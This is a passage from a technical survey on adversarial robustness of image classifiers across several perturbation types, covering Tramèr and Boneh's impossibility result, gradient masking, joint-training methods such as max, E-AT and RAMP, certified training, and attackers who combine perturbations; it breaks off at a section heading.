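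*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives more evidence that protection can carry over. It took 40 networks already trained on large collections and trained them further on six small sets of pictures, using l-infinity noise of up to 4/255. The tests added l1 noise, l2 noise and ordinary damage such as blur and snow. On two of the six sets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite pictures, the best network stayed above 80% accuracy under every kind of change. Networks that ranked high under one kind also tended to rank high under the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical order.

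This correlation is limited evidence because it measures only how the networks rank. Every network could lose 40 points of accuracy under l1 noise without changing it. Some of the correlation probably also reflects general quality, since a network that often misclassifies unaltered pictures will do badly under any attack. The two sets with accuracy above 80% are stronger evidence, although they are the best results from a large search and the other four sets fell short.

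*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks. For Gowal's network, the three accuracies in the table average 46.6%, 37.5 points above the lowest. Such gaps depend heavily on which attacks and networks the tester includes, so neither figure is a general estimate of the loss.

Coverage can be narrow even within one attack type. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined an attack that lays a coloured mask over a picture. A network trained on masks in one colour scheme remained more vulnerable to masks in two others. Adding a second scheme to training helped with that scheme, but all the retrained networks did worse on a third that none of them had trained on. The network trained on the most varied masks did best, which suggests that variety in training can widen coverage somewhat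 beyond the examples used.

### Why resisting one type can rule out resisting another

A defender could fix these failures by training on more attack types if they occur only because training on one type does nothing about the others. But resistance to one type can also conflict with resistance to another. Tramèr and Boneh showed this in a simple artificial task where the features that resist one attack type are the ones the other destroys, so no classifier can resist both.

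The task has two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, which are equally common. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$ and many weak features $x_1, \dots, x_d$:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1).$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label, to $+\eta$ or $-\eta$. The shift is $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$, so it shrinks as the number of weak features grows. Given the label, all the features are independent.

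Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\alpha = 2$, which makes $\eta = 0.02$. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of $+200$ or $-200$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well by using the strong feature alone or the weak features together.

One attacker can add l-infinity noise of up to $2\eta = 0.04$, and another can add l1 noise of up to 2.

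- The l-infinity attacker can barely change the strong feature, which is always 1 or $-1$. They can shift every weak feature by 0.04, however, which moves the sum by 400 and reverses its mean.
- The l1 attacker can turn the strong feature from 1 to $-1$, which uses the whole limit of 2. If they spend the same amount on the weak features, the sum moves by only 2.

A classifier that uses the strong feature resists l-infinity noise and fails against l1 noise. A classifier that uses the weak features does the reverse. One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two and resist both attacks, but Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem rules this out. For every classifier $f$,

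$$\frac{1}{2}\big(R(f;S_\infty) + R(f;S_1)\big) \ge \frac{1}{2},$$

where $S_\infty$ contains the l-infinity changes of up to $2\eta$ and $S_1$ the l1 changes of up to 2. Guessing the same label every time already gives an average error of one half, so no classifier can do better than that.

The proof needs only one fixed change from each attacker. The l-infinity attacker subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature. This moves their mean from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so the weak features now have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. The l1 attacker replaces $x_0$ with $-x_0$, which does the same to the strong feature. There are four cases:

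| True label | Attack | Strong feature looks like label | Weak features look like label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | l-infinity | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | l1 | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | l-infinity | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | l1 | $-1$ | $+1$ |

In the first two rows, the inputs have identical distributions but opposite true labels. The same holds for the last two rows. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ answers $+1$ on inputs like those in the first two rows, and let $q$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ on inputs like those in the last two. Since the labels are equally common, the accuracies are

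$$\text{under l-infinity noise: } \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \qquad \text{under l1 noise: } \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p).$$

These two accuracies add up to 1, whatever $p$ and $q$ are, so a classifier that gains accuracy against one attack loses the same amount against the other. The two errors therefore also add up to 1, and their average is one half. Attackers who look for the worst change within their limits can only raise the errors, so the average error is at least one half, which completes the proof. The union error is never below the average error, so it is also at least one half.

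Neither change depends on the classifier, so the attackers need to know only the input, its label and $\eta$. Even a defender who knows the attack exactly and retrains on unlimited examples of it gets only 50% right if the attacker tosses a coin for each input to decide which of the two changes to make. Half of the altered inputs with each label then look like the first two rows of the table and half look like the last two, so an altered input carries no information about its label.

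Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of attack types mutually exclusive perturbations. In a task with two labels, every classifier then has an average error of at least one half against the pair. The argument also works for other pairs of norms, $\ell_p$ and $\ell_q$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$ and $p < 2$. It does not apply to the $\ell_2$ norm, which would pair with itself.

Whether two attack types are mutually exclusive can depend on the attackers' limits. In another example with the same kind of data, Tramèr and Boneh reduced the l-infinity limit from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$ and raised the l1 limit to 3. They then found a classifier with a union error of at most 35%. It uses the sign of the strong feature and ignores its size, so an l1 attacker gains nothing by pushing that feature further once its sign has changed.

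A similar conflict exists between l-infinity noise and rotations or shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like the pixels of a picture, and let the strong feature vary slightly around the label. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. After such a shift, a classifier that reads the usual position will get a weak feature instead. Using only the weak features outside those 49 positions makes a classifier resistant to shifts, but l-infinity noise can still reverse those features.

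The proof is harder because a shift hides the strong feature without reversing it. The central step is to show that the feature is hard to pick out once the attacker mixes it with many weak ones, so shifted inputs with one label look almost the same as noisy inputs with the other. If the feature can move to $N$ positions, the average error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, which approaches one half as $N$ grows. For 49 positions and $\alpha = 2$, separate classifiers can each keep their error below 10% against one of the two attacks, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% against both.

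### How far the artificial task explains real classifiers

The theorem covers one artificial distribution, and Tramèr and Boneh say that real data are much more complicated. They do not claim that successful attacks are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial patterns in the data, and that these patterns share some properties with the weak and strong features of the task.

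Several measurements fit this hypothesis. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on l-infinity noise did worst under l1 noise, which the theorem pairs with l-infinity noise, and the networks trained on l2 noise were more balanced. Li and colleagues' explanation for malware also contrasts many small changes with a few concentrated ones. This is not strong confirmation, because the simpler explanation, that the networks had never trained on the other type, predicts much the same results.

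The two explanations predict different results when a defence trains on both types. If the only problem is missing training, one network should be as robust to each type as a network trained on that type alone, given enough capacity and data. If the types conflict, it should remain less robust however long it trains. Tramèr and Boneh's networks trained on several types were less robust than the single-type networks, though they did far better than the theorem would allow if it described CIFAR-10.

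The results for single-type training also show that the conflict on real images is only partial. The CIFAR-10 network trained on l1 noise kept more than half its accuracy under both kinds of noise, on a task where guessing gets 10% right. Singh's ImageNet network was at least 40.9% accurate under both l1 and l-infinity noise. People can also recognise a photograph with faint noise, a few wrong pixels or a slight tilt, so photographs must contain features that survive all three. The theorem is best read as proof that a conflict can exist and as a plausible reason for part of the loss, rather than as a limit on what image classifiers can achieve.

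There is also little evidence that training on one attack type makes a network worse against another. On MNIST, the noise-trained network was 12.1% accurate under l1 noise, compared with 12.4% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy under l1 noise from zero to 16.4%. These comparisons could not have shown much harm, because the undefended networks had little or no accuracy to lose. Still, they suggest that the usual risk of a single-type defence is a false sense of security, and that it seldom leaves defenders much worse off than having no defence.

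### Gradient masking

Some of the protection that appears to be lost when the attacker changes attack type never existed, because the defence only masked the network's gradients. Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case in their MNIST network trained on l-infinity noise of up to 0.3. They tested it under l2 noise with several algorithms and compared it with a network trained on l2 noise.

| Attack algorithm for l2 noise | Trained on l-infinity noise | Trained on l2 noise |
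|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| Worst result of all the algorithms on each picture | 11.3% | 71.8% |

Under projected gradient descent alone, the network that had never trained on l2 noise looks slightly better against it than the one that had. Under the combined attacks, the network trained on l2 noise is better by 60 points. Gradient-based attacks were also misleading for l1 noise. The l-infinity network was 66.9% accurate under the best gradient-based algorithm that Tramèr and Boneh designed for l1 noise, but only 15.0% accurate under an algorithm without gradients.

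The cause lies in the network's first layer. Training had produced filters that compute approximately

$$z = \max(0,\; a(x - 0.3)),$$

where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel and $a$ is a positive constant. The output is zero unless the brightness is above 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black background with a brightness of 0, and an l-infinity attacker can raise them to 0.3 at most. The filter therefore removes all noise of this type from the background. A similar filter with a threshold of 0.7 deals with the white pixels, which start at 1 and can't fall below 0.7.

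An l1 or l2 attacker can change fewer pixels by larger amounts. If they raise a black pixel to 0.5, the filter's output rises from zero to $0.2a$, and a few such pixels may be enough to change the label. Projected gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at the starting point to find those pixels. But the filter is flat below 0.3, so the slope through it is zero for every black pixel and doesn't show which ones to change. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem because it uses only the network's labels.

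Gradient-based search works properly in the original l-infinity test because changes of up to 0.3 keep nearly every pixel on the same side of the filters' thresholds, so the loss has no sudden steps within that perturbation set. The network's 91.1% accuracy under l-infinity noise therefore appears to be genuine. Gradient masking can be absent for the attack type that the designer tested but severe for another, so a tester who only changes the norm in the same gradient-based algorithm may wrongly conclude that the defence transfers.

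Adversarial training doesn't prevent gradient masking, because it lowers the loss only on the alterations that its attack algorithm finds. Hiding harmful alterations from the algorithm lowers this loss as much as removing them would. Tramèr and Boneh's l2-trained network could have reached a lower training loss by adopting the same threshold filters, but training happened to make it genuinely robust instead. Their MNIST networks trained on several kinds of noise did learn to mask gradients.

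Comparing attack algorithms can reveal gradient masking. An algorithm that uses gradients has more information than one that sees only labels, so it should normally do more damage. If it does much less, the gradients are probably misleading. By this test, masking does not explain the CIFAR-10 results. Under l1 noise, the gradient-based algorithms cut the l-infinity network's accuracy to below 20%, while the one without gradients left it at 52.7%, so the network did lack protection against l1 noise.

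Masking also occurs in newer networks and on images without MNIST's black backgrounds. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, trains a network to give similar answers on altered and unaltered inputs. Talluri describes a 2025 finding by Li and other researchers, a different group from the malware team, that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight on this similarity. Two developers who both use TRADES may therefore need different tests to find out whether their networks are robust.

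## Can one classifier be trained to resist several attack types at once?

One classifier can learn to resist several attack types, though it usually resists each one less well than a classifier trained against that type alone. Joint training, which means training on several types at once, has raised the union accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network under l-infinity, l2 and l1 noise from about 8% to over 50%. The methods differ mainly in which alterations they train on. That choice also determines how much computing time adversarial training needs, because most of the time is spent searching for alterations.

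### Four ways to train on several types

Suppose there are $n$ attack types, and that $\delta_i$ is the most damaging alteration that an attack algorithm finds for type $i$ on a given input. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two losses, known as "max" and "avg":

$$L_{\text{max}} = \max_i L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y), \qquad L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y).$$

If the losses on three altered versions of a picture, one for each attack type, are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3, the max strategy trains only on the third version and so targets the union error. The avg strategy trains on all three, with a mean loss of 1.0, and so targets the average error. Under avg, low losses on two attack types can offset a high loss on the third.

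Both methods run every attack on every batch, so with three attack types they need about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Max then discards two of the three results, even when the losses are almost equal and the choice is nearly arbitrary.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the three separate searches with a single one. At each step, their method tries the steepest step for each norm $p$ and keeps whichever raises the loss most:

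$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S_p}\left(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\right), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L(\theta, x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}, y).$$

Here $v_p$ is the steepest step for norm $p$, and $\Pi_{S_p}$ projects the result back into that norm's ball. If the l-infinity step would bring the loss to 1.2, the l2 step to 1.5 and the l1 step to 1.4, the search takes the l2 step and compares all three again from there. The final alteration always lies inside at least one of the balls, and therefore within their union. The training loss is $L$ at that alteration. All three candidate steps use the same gradient, so training takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

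The method that needs the least compute, which Madaan and other researchers proposed in 2021, draws one attack type $i$ at random for each batch and trains only on that type's loss, $L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y)$. Over many batches this averages out to the avg loss, with about as much compute as training on a single type.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 18-layer network. The limits were 8/255 for l-infinity noise, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, and later work treats these limits as standard. The last column gives the time for one pass through the training images. The next part of this section explains the method in the last row.

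| Training method | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity noise only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| Random draw | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| Steepest step | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
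| l1 and l-infinity only | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

The random draw matches avg and takes a third as long, as expected if both minimise the same average. Max and the steepest-step method gain about four points of union accuracy over avg, but lose about four points of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Maini and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage for the steepest-step method. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method. They also found that max and avg could work well on one dataset and badly on another. In the later comparison, max did just as well as the steepest-step method, whose clearest advantage is therefore that it takes a third less time.

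### Why two norms can stand in for the norms between them

A defender who wants resistance to l1, l2 and l-infinity noise may not need to train on l2 noise, because of a geometric result in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019). The result covers every norm of the form $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the l1 or l2 norm, and the norm approaches l-infinity as $p$ grows.

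Suppose that no l1 alteration up to $\varepsilon_1$ and no l-infinity alteration up to $\varepsilon_\infty$ changes a classifier's answer, and that neither ball contains the other. Any l2 alteration small enough to fit inside one of the two balls must then fail as well. For inputs with $d$ values, the smallest l2 norm outside both balls is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}.$$

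With the standard CIFAR-10 limits and $d = 3072$, this comes to about 0.218. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but it is well below the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

The guarantee is almost three times as large for a linear classifier. This kind of classifier multiplies each input value by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and classifies the input by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Let $m$ be the distance between the total and the threshold.

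- An l1 attacker does best to spend the whole limit on the value with the largest weight, which moves the total by $\varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i|$.
- An l-infinity attacker moves every value as far as allowed, which moves the total by $\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i|$.
- An l2 attacker can move the total by at most $\varepsilon_2 \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$.

If the first two attackers fail, both of their amounts are below $m$. Since $\sum_i w_i^2$ is at most $\max_i |w_i| \times \sum_i |w_i|$, it is below $m^2/(\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty)$. The l2 attacker therefore fails too if $\varepsilon_2 \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$.

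Croce and Hein prove a slightly sharper version for every norm between l1 and l-infinity. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every point on a line between the two balls does too. The smallest $\ell_p$ norm outside this larger region is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1,$$

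where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. For the standard limits, $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty = 12 \times 255/8 = 382.5$, so $\alpha = 0.5$. With $p = q = 2$, the guaranteed l2 limit is $12/\sqrt{382.25} \approx 0.614$, comfortably above 0.5. (The 2022 paper prints 0.6178, which doesn't match its own formula.)

Many common neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they behave like a linear classifier within each of many small regions of inputs. Croce and Hein conjectured that the larger guarantee would hold approximately for these networks. To test this, they trained networks with several pairs of l1 and l-infinity limits. The linear formula gave nearly the same l2 guarantee for every pair, while the guarantee for arbitrary classifiers ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks were about equally robust to l2 noise, as the linear formula predicts.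 This is good evidence for the conjecture, but it doesn't prove that any particular network resists l2 noise.

Their training method, E-AT, therefore uses only the two extreme norms, l1 and l-infinity. It runs one of the two attacks on each batch, so it takes about as much computation as training on a single type. In the table above, the E-AT network kept 66.4% accuracy under l2 noise without training on it. The networks that trained on l2 noise alongside the other types kept between 65.9% and 68.4%.

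E-AT is also useful for fine-tuning, which means briefly training an existing network further. That network may already resist noise under one of the two norms, so E-AT trains it more on the other. For each batch, it picks a norm with probability proportional to the network's recent error rate under that norm. If the network gets 90% of pictures wrong under l1 noise and 45% wrong under l-infinity noise, E-AT uses l1 noise for about two thirds of the batches.

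Croce and Hein took a large CIFAR-10 network that had trained only on l-infinity noise and raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% with three passes through the training pictures. On ImageNet, a single pass raised a network's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, with limits of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. A developer with an existing single-type defence can therefore get much of the benefit of joint training without starting again.

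The shortcut can fail if the l2 limit is larger than the formula allows. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tripled the l2 limit on CIFAR-10 to 1.5, far above the formula's limit of 0.614. E-AT was weakest against l2 noise, and its union accuracy was 25.5%, while a network trained with max reached 35.6%. It is worth working out the formula before leaving a norm out of training.

### RAMP and later methods

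A network can quickly lose its old robustness as fine-tuning adds a new kind. Jiang and Singh found that a network that resisted l-infinity noise lost much of that resistance after one pass of training on l1 noise. RAMP is designed to preserve the original robustness in two ways.

The first is an extra term in the loss. RAMP picks the two attack types whose balls have the largest volume, which are l1 and l-infinity at the standard limits, and runs both attacks on each picture. It then minimises

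$$L = L_{\text{max}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_q^{(i)}(j)\,\log\frac{p_q^{(i)}(j)}{p_r^{(i)}(j)}.$$

Here $q$ is the attack type the network already resists and $r$ is the new one. The network gives class $j$ the probability $p_q^{(i)}(j)$ when attack $q$ alters picture $i$, and $p_r^{(i)}(j)$ when attack $r$ does. The sum covers only the $n_c$ pictures that the network still classifies correctly under $q$. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under $q$ but 0.4 and 0.6 under $r$, that picture adds about 0.33 to the sum. If the probabilities match, it adds nothing. The term therefore pushes the network to give these pictures the same probabilities under $r$ as under $q$.

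The second part of RAMP tries to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Starting from the same network, RAMP does one pass of ordinary training and one of adversarial training, then compares how each changed every layer. If the two changes to a layer point in broadly the same direction, RAMP mixes some of the ordinary change into the adversarial one. If they point in opposite directions, it discards the ordinary change. The ordinary pass adds little time, taking about 6 seconds on a small network compared with 78 for the adversarial pass. Overall, RAMP takes longer to train than E-AT but less time than max.

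Jiang and Singh report these results at the standard limits, with E-AT rerun for comparison:

| Pictures and network | Method | Unaltered | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large network | E-AT | 89.6% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | RAMP | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, medium network | E-AT | 89.3% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, medium network | RAMP | 89.2% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet, transformer | E-AT | 68.4% | 23.4% |
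| ImageNet, transformer | RAMP | 66.0% | 29.1% |

The advantage on ImageNet may be smaller than it looks, since Croce and Hein had measured 26.7% for their own run of E-AT on that kind of network. RAMP also gained very little over max when training the 18-layer network from scratch. Its union accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for max, and repeated runs of each method varied by about as much as this 0.6-point difference.

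Later methods have made modest progress. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty to RAMP that discourages correlations between the network's weights. At an l-infinity limit of 2/255, it raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.1% to 59.9%. Both figures are higher than RAMP's 53.3% only because the l-infinity limit is a quarter of the standard one. With the standard l-infinity limit and the tripled l2 limit, union accuracy rose from 37.1% to 37.5%.

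In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on both l1 and l-infinity noise at the standard limits, using one norm per batch. Their convolutional networks, the traditional design for image recognition, reached 35–41% union accuracy, compared with 2–10% after training on l-infinity noise alone. For one of these networks, joint training took 51 hours and 59 minutes, 12 minutes longer than training on l-infinity noise alone.

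Joint training added much less to their transformers, a newer design. One transformer's union accuracy was 28.1% after training on l-infinity noise alone and 29.6% after joint training. Training on l-infinity noise had already given it 32.6% accuracy under l1 noise, so there was less to gain. Training on l-infinity noise doesn't always help transformers this much. Two ImageNet transformers that Croce and Hein tested, also trained only on l-infinity noise, were about 3% accurate under l1 noise of up to 255.

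Yan and colleagues also found that robustness to one attack type can collapse late in joint training. One network's accuracy under l1 noise fell from 47.7% at its best point to 11.1% at the end, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by ten points. A developer who monitored only accuracy on unaltered pictures would have kept the less robust version.

None of these later results exceeds RAMP's 53.3% at the standard limits, though they come from smaller networks. Comparing results also takes care because researchers don't always mean the same thing by "union". *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses the word for the average of the accuracies under l-infinity and l2 noise, which can be much higher than the true union accuracy. Robustness is also lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a union accuracy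 of only 15.2% for the steepest-step method.

### What joint training costs

A jointly trained network usually resists each type less well than a specialist does. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 specialists from 2019 were 71.0% accurate under l-infinity noise and 66.2% under l1 noise, so a network that matched both could have had a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. Their max network reached 61.1%, which puts the cost of joint training at no more than 5.1 points. (Their limits were smaller than today's standard ones, which is why 61.1% is higher than RAMP's result.)

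Croce and Hein's 18-layer networks show a similar loss of accuracy. The specialists had 48.1% accuracy under l-infinity noise, 68.7% under l2 and 59.5% under l1, so the ceiling on union accuracy was 48.1%, and max came within 4.1 points of it. The max network lost 2.4 points under l-infinity noise and 2.7 under l2, but 10.9 under l1. This is sensible for a defender who cares about the union, because l-infinity noise is the hardest of the three to resist and limits the score. With avg, the loss was more even between l1 and l-infinity noise, which left union accuracy lower than max's.

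Joint training raised the 18-layer network's union accuracy from 6.3% to 44.0%, so most of the protection lost when the attacker changes type was lost because the network hadn't trained on the other types. The remaining gap of about four points could come from a real conflict between types, or from a network that is too small or hasn't trained enough. The gap is wider for RAMP's largest network, which has 53.3% union accuracy and started from a network with 65.6% accuracy under l-infinity noise. Some of that gap may be due to brief fine-tuning instead of full joint training.

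Joint training also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, but most of this reduction also occurs with training on l-infinity noise alone. Croce and Hein trained a larger CIFAR-10 network in several ways without extra data. It classified 94.4% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training, 87.8% after training on l2 noise, 81.9% after training on l-infinity noise, and 79–82% after joint training. Joint training therefore lowered accuracy by at most about three points compared with l-infinity training, and by about six to nine points compared with l2 training.

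Whether a more robust network is worth its lower ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. In the first table, max has 3.9 points more union accuracy than avg but 4.2 points less accuracy on unaltered pictures. Max therefore makes fewer mistakes than avg only when more than about half of all inputs come from an attacker who picks the best attack type each time. For a service that rarely faces attacks, avg or the random draw would make fewer mistakes, but max could still be the better choice if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

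### Certified robustness

All the robust accuracies so far were measured by running attacks, so a better attack algorithm could lower them. Certified accuracy counts only the inputs for which a proof shows that the classifier stays correct under every alteration in the perturbation set. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its measured accuracy.

A common way to get such a proof is interval bound propagation, which follows the whole range of possible inputs through the network. Suppose an input value $x$ is 0.5 and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the correct class's score is $2x$ and the other class's score is $1-x$, the correct class scores between 0.8 and 1.2 and the other class scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The correct class's lowest possible score, 0.8, is above the other class's highest, 0.6, so no allowed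 change can alter the label.

The method can also fail to certify a safe input. Suppose $x$ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two scores are $x+0.1$ and $x$. The correct score, $x+0.1$, is always higher, but the method computes ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6, which overlap, because it doesn't account for both scores depending on the same $x$. Errors like this build up over many layers, so developers train networks to keep the ranges narrow.

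Croce and Hein used their geometric result to certify networks against several norms at once. Their training method enlarges the region around each training image in which the network is exactly linear, and pushes the boundaries between classes further away, measured in both l1 and l-infinity distance. The linear formula can then be used inside that region to prove robustness for every norm in between. In their 2022 paper, they say this works only for small networks and fairly small limits on the attacker's changes.

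*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) adapted the ideas behind max and RAMP to certified training. Its framework, CURE, trains on l2 and l-infinity noise and encourages the network to keep similar safety margins under both. Separate verification software then checks the finished network. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 1 for l1.

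| Certified training | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Larger of the two losses | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Certified protection transfers between norms as poorly as measured protection does, and joint training again recovers much of what is lost. On MNIST, CURE raised certified union accuracy from 38.5% to 70.5% and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10, the gain was from 3.5% to 29.3%, which is the 25.8% given in the paper's abstract.

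Certified networks lose much of their accuracy on harder pictures. The network with the best certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 60% of unaltered pictures, and its l1 limit is only a twelfth of the one in RAMP's tests. RAMP's best network classifies 90.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a much higher measured union accuracy, but nobody has proved how much of that robustness would survive a stronger attack.

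## Does combining attack types do more damage than choosing one?

The attackers described so far apply one type of alteration to each input, even when they can choose which. An attacker could also combine types, for example by tilting a picture slightly and adding faint noise. Combining types often does more damage than choosing one, but the difference depends on the types and on how much of each the attacker may use. In some experiments the attacker must split one budget between the types, while in others it may use each type up to its full limit.

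### Splitting one budget

Tramèr and Boneh define an "affine" attacker, who divides a single budget between two attack types. For each input, the attacker picks a share $\beta$ between 0 and 1, uses that share of the first type's limit, and uses the rest on the second type:

$$S_{\text{affine}} = \{\, r_1 + r_2 \;:\; r_1 \in \beta S_1,\; r_2 \in (1-\beta) S_2,\; 0 \le \beta \le 1 \,\}.$$

The plus sign here means applying both alterations. Suppose the limits are 4/255 for l-infinity noise, 30 degrees for rotations and 3 pixels for shifts. An attacker who splits the budget evenly can add noise of up to 2/255, rotate the picture by up to 15 degrees and shift it by up to 1.5 pixels. The affine attacker can also use only one type by setting $\beta$ to 0 or 1, so it is at least as strong as an attacker who chooses one type.

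For two kinds of noise and a linear classifier, splitting gains nothing. Suppose the classifier's score for an input is 11, and the label changes if the score drops below zero. Full l-infinity noise can lower the score by 10, and full l1 noise can lower it by 8. A linear classifier responds to noise in proportion, so half of each lowers the score by $5 + 4 = 9$. In general, the attacker can lower it by at most

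$$\beta \times 10 + (1-\beta) \times 8 \le 10.$$

A weighted average never exceeds the larger of its two values, so the attacker does just as well by putting the whole budget into l-infinity noise. The same argument applies to a neural network that behaves linearly within reach of both kinds of noise.

Combining attack types can do more damage than choosing one when the classifier is non-linear. In one version of Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, described earlier, a non-linear classifier has an error below 35% against an attacker who chooses between l-infinity and l1 noise. The affine attacker, who splits the budget between the two, uses one third of the l1 budget to move the strong feature to exactly zero and two thirds of the l-infinity budget to shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. The altered inputs then have the same distribution whatever their label, so every classifier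 has an error of at least 50%.

Combining noise with rotations or shifts can help the attacker even when the classifier is linear, because a smaller shift doesn't always do proportionally less damage. For example, moving an important feature by one pixel may do as much harm as moving it by three.

Tramèr and Boneh's proof uses this in their artificial task. For example, an input might have a score of 11, which full noise would lower by 10. The most damaging shift, which swaps the strong feature with a neighbour, would also lower it by 10. Neither attack changes the label on its own. But if the full budget lets the strong feature reach 49 positions, this swap needs only 2/49 of that budget. The attacker can spend the other 47/49 on noise, which lowers the score by a further 9.6, to $11 - 10 - 9.6 = -8.6$. The theorem shows that such inputs exist for linear classifiers that give every feature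 a positive weight and the strong feature the largest one, but not how common these inputs are.

Tramèr and Boneh also tested the affine attacker on three networks they had trained with the "max" strategy, which uses the most damaging single attack type for each picture.

| Pictures | Attack types | Accuracy if the attacker chooses | Accuracy if the attacker splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity noise, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
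| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity noise, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity noise, l1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

On MNIST, splitting the budget between noise and rotation raised the error rate from 16.2% to 37.4%. Splitting it between the two kinds of noise fooled the network on only about 31 more of the 1,000 test pictures. Tramèr and Boneh take this small difference as a sign that the network is close to linear near the data.

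The networks had never trained on split alterations, so training on them might reduce the drop in accuracy. But the attack tried only randomly chosen rotations and shifts, so a more thorough search might have lowered accuracy further.

### Applying every change in full

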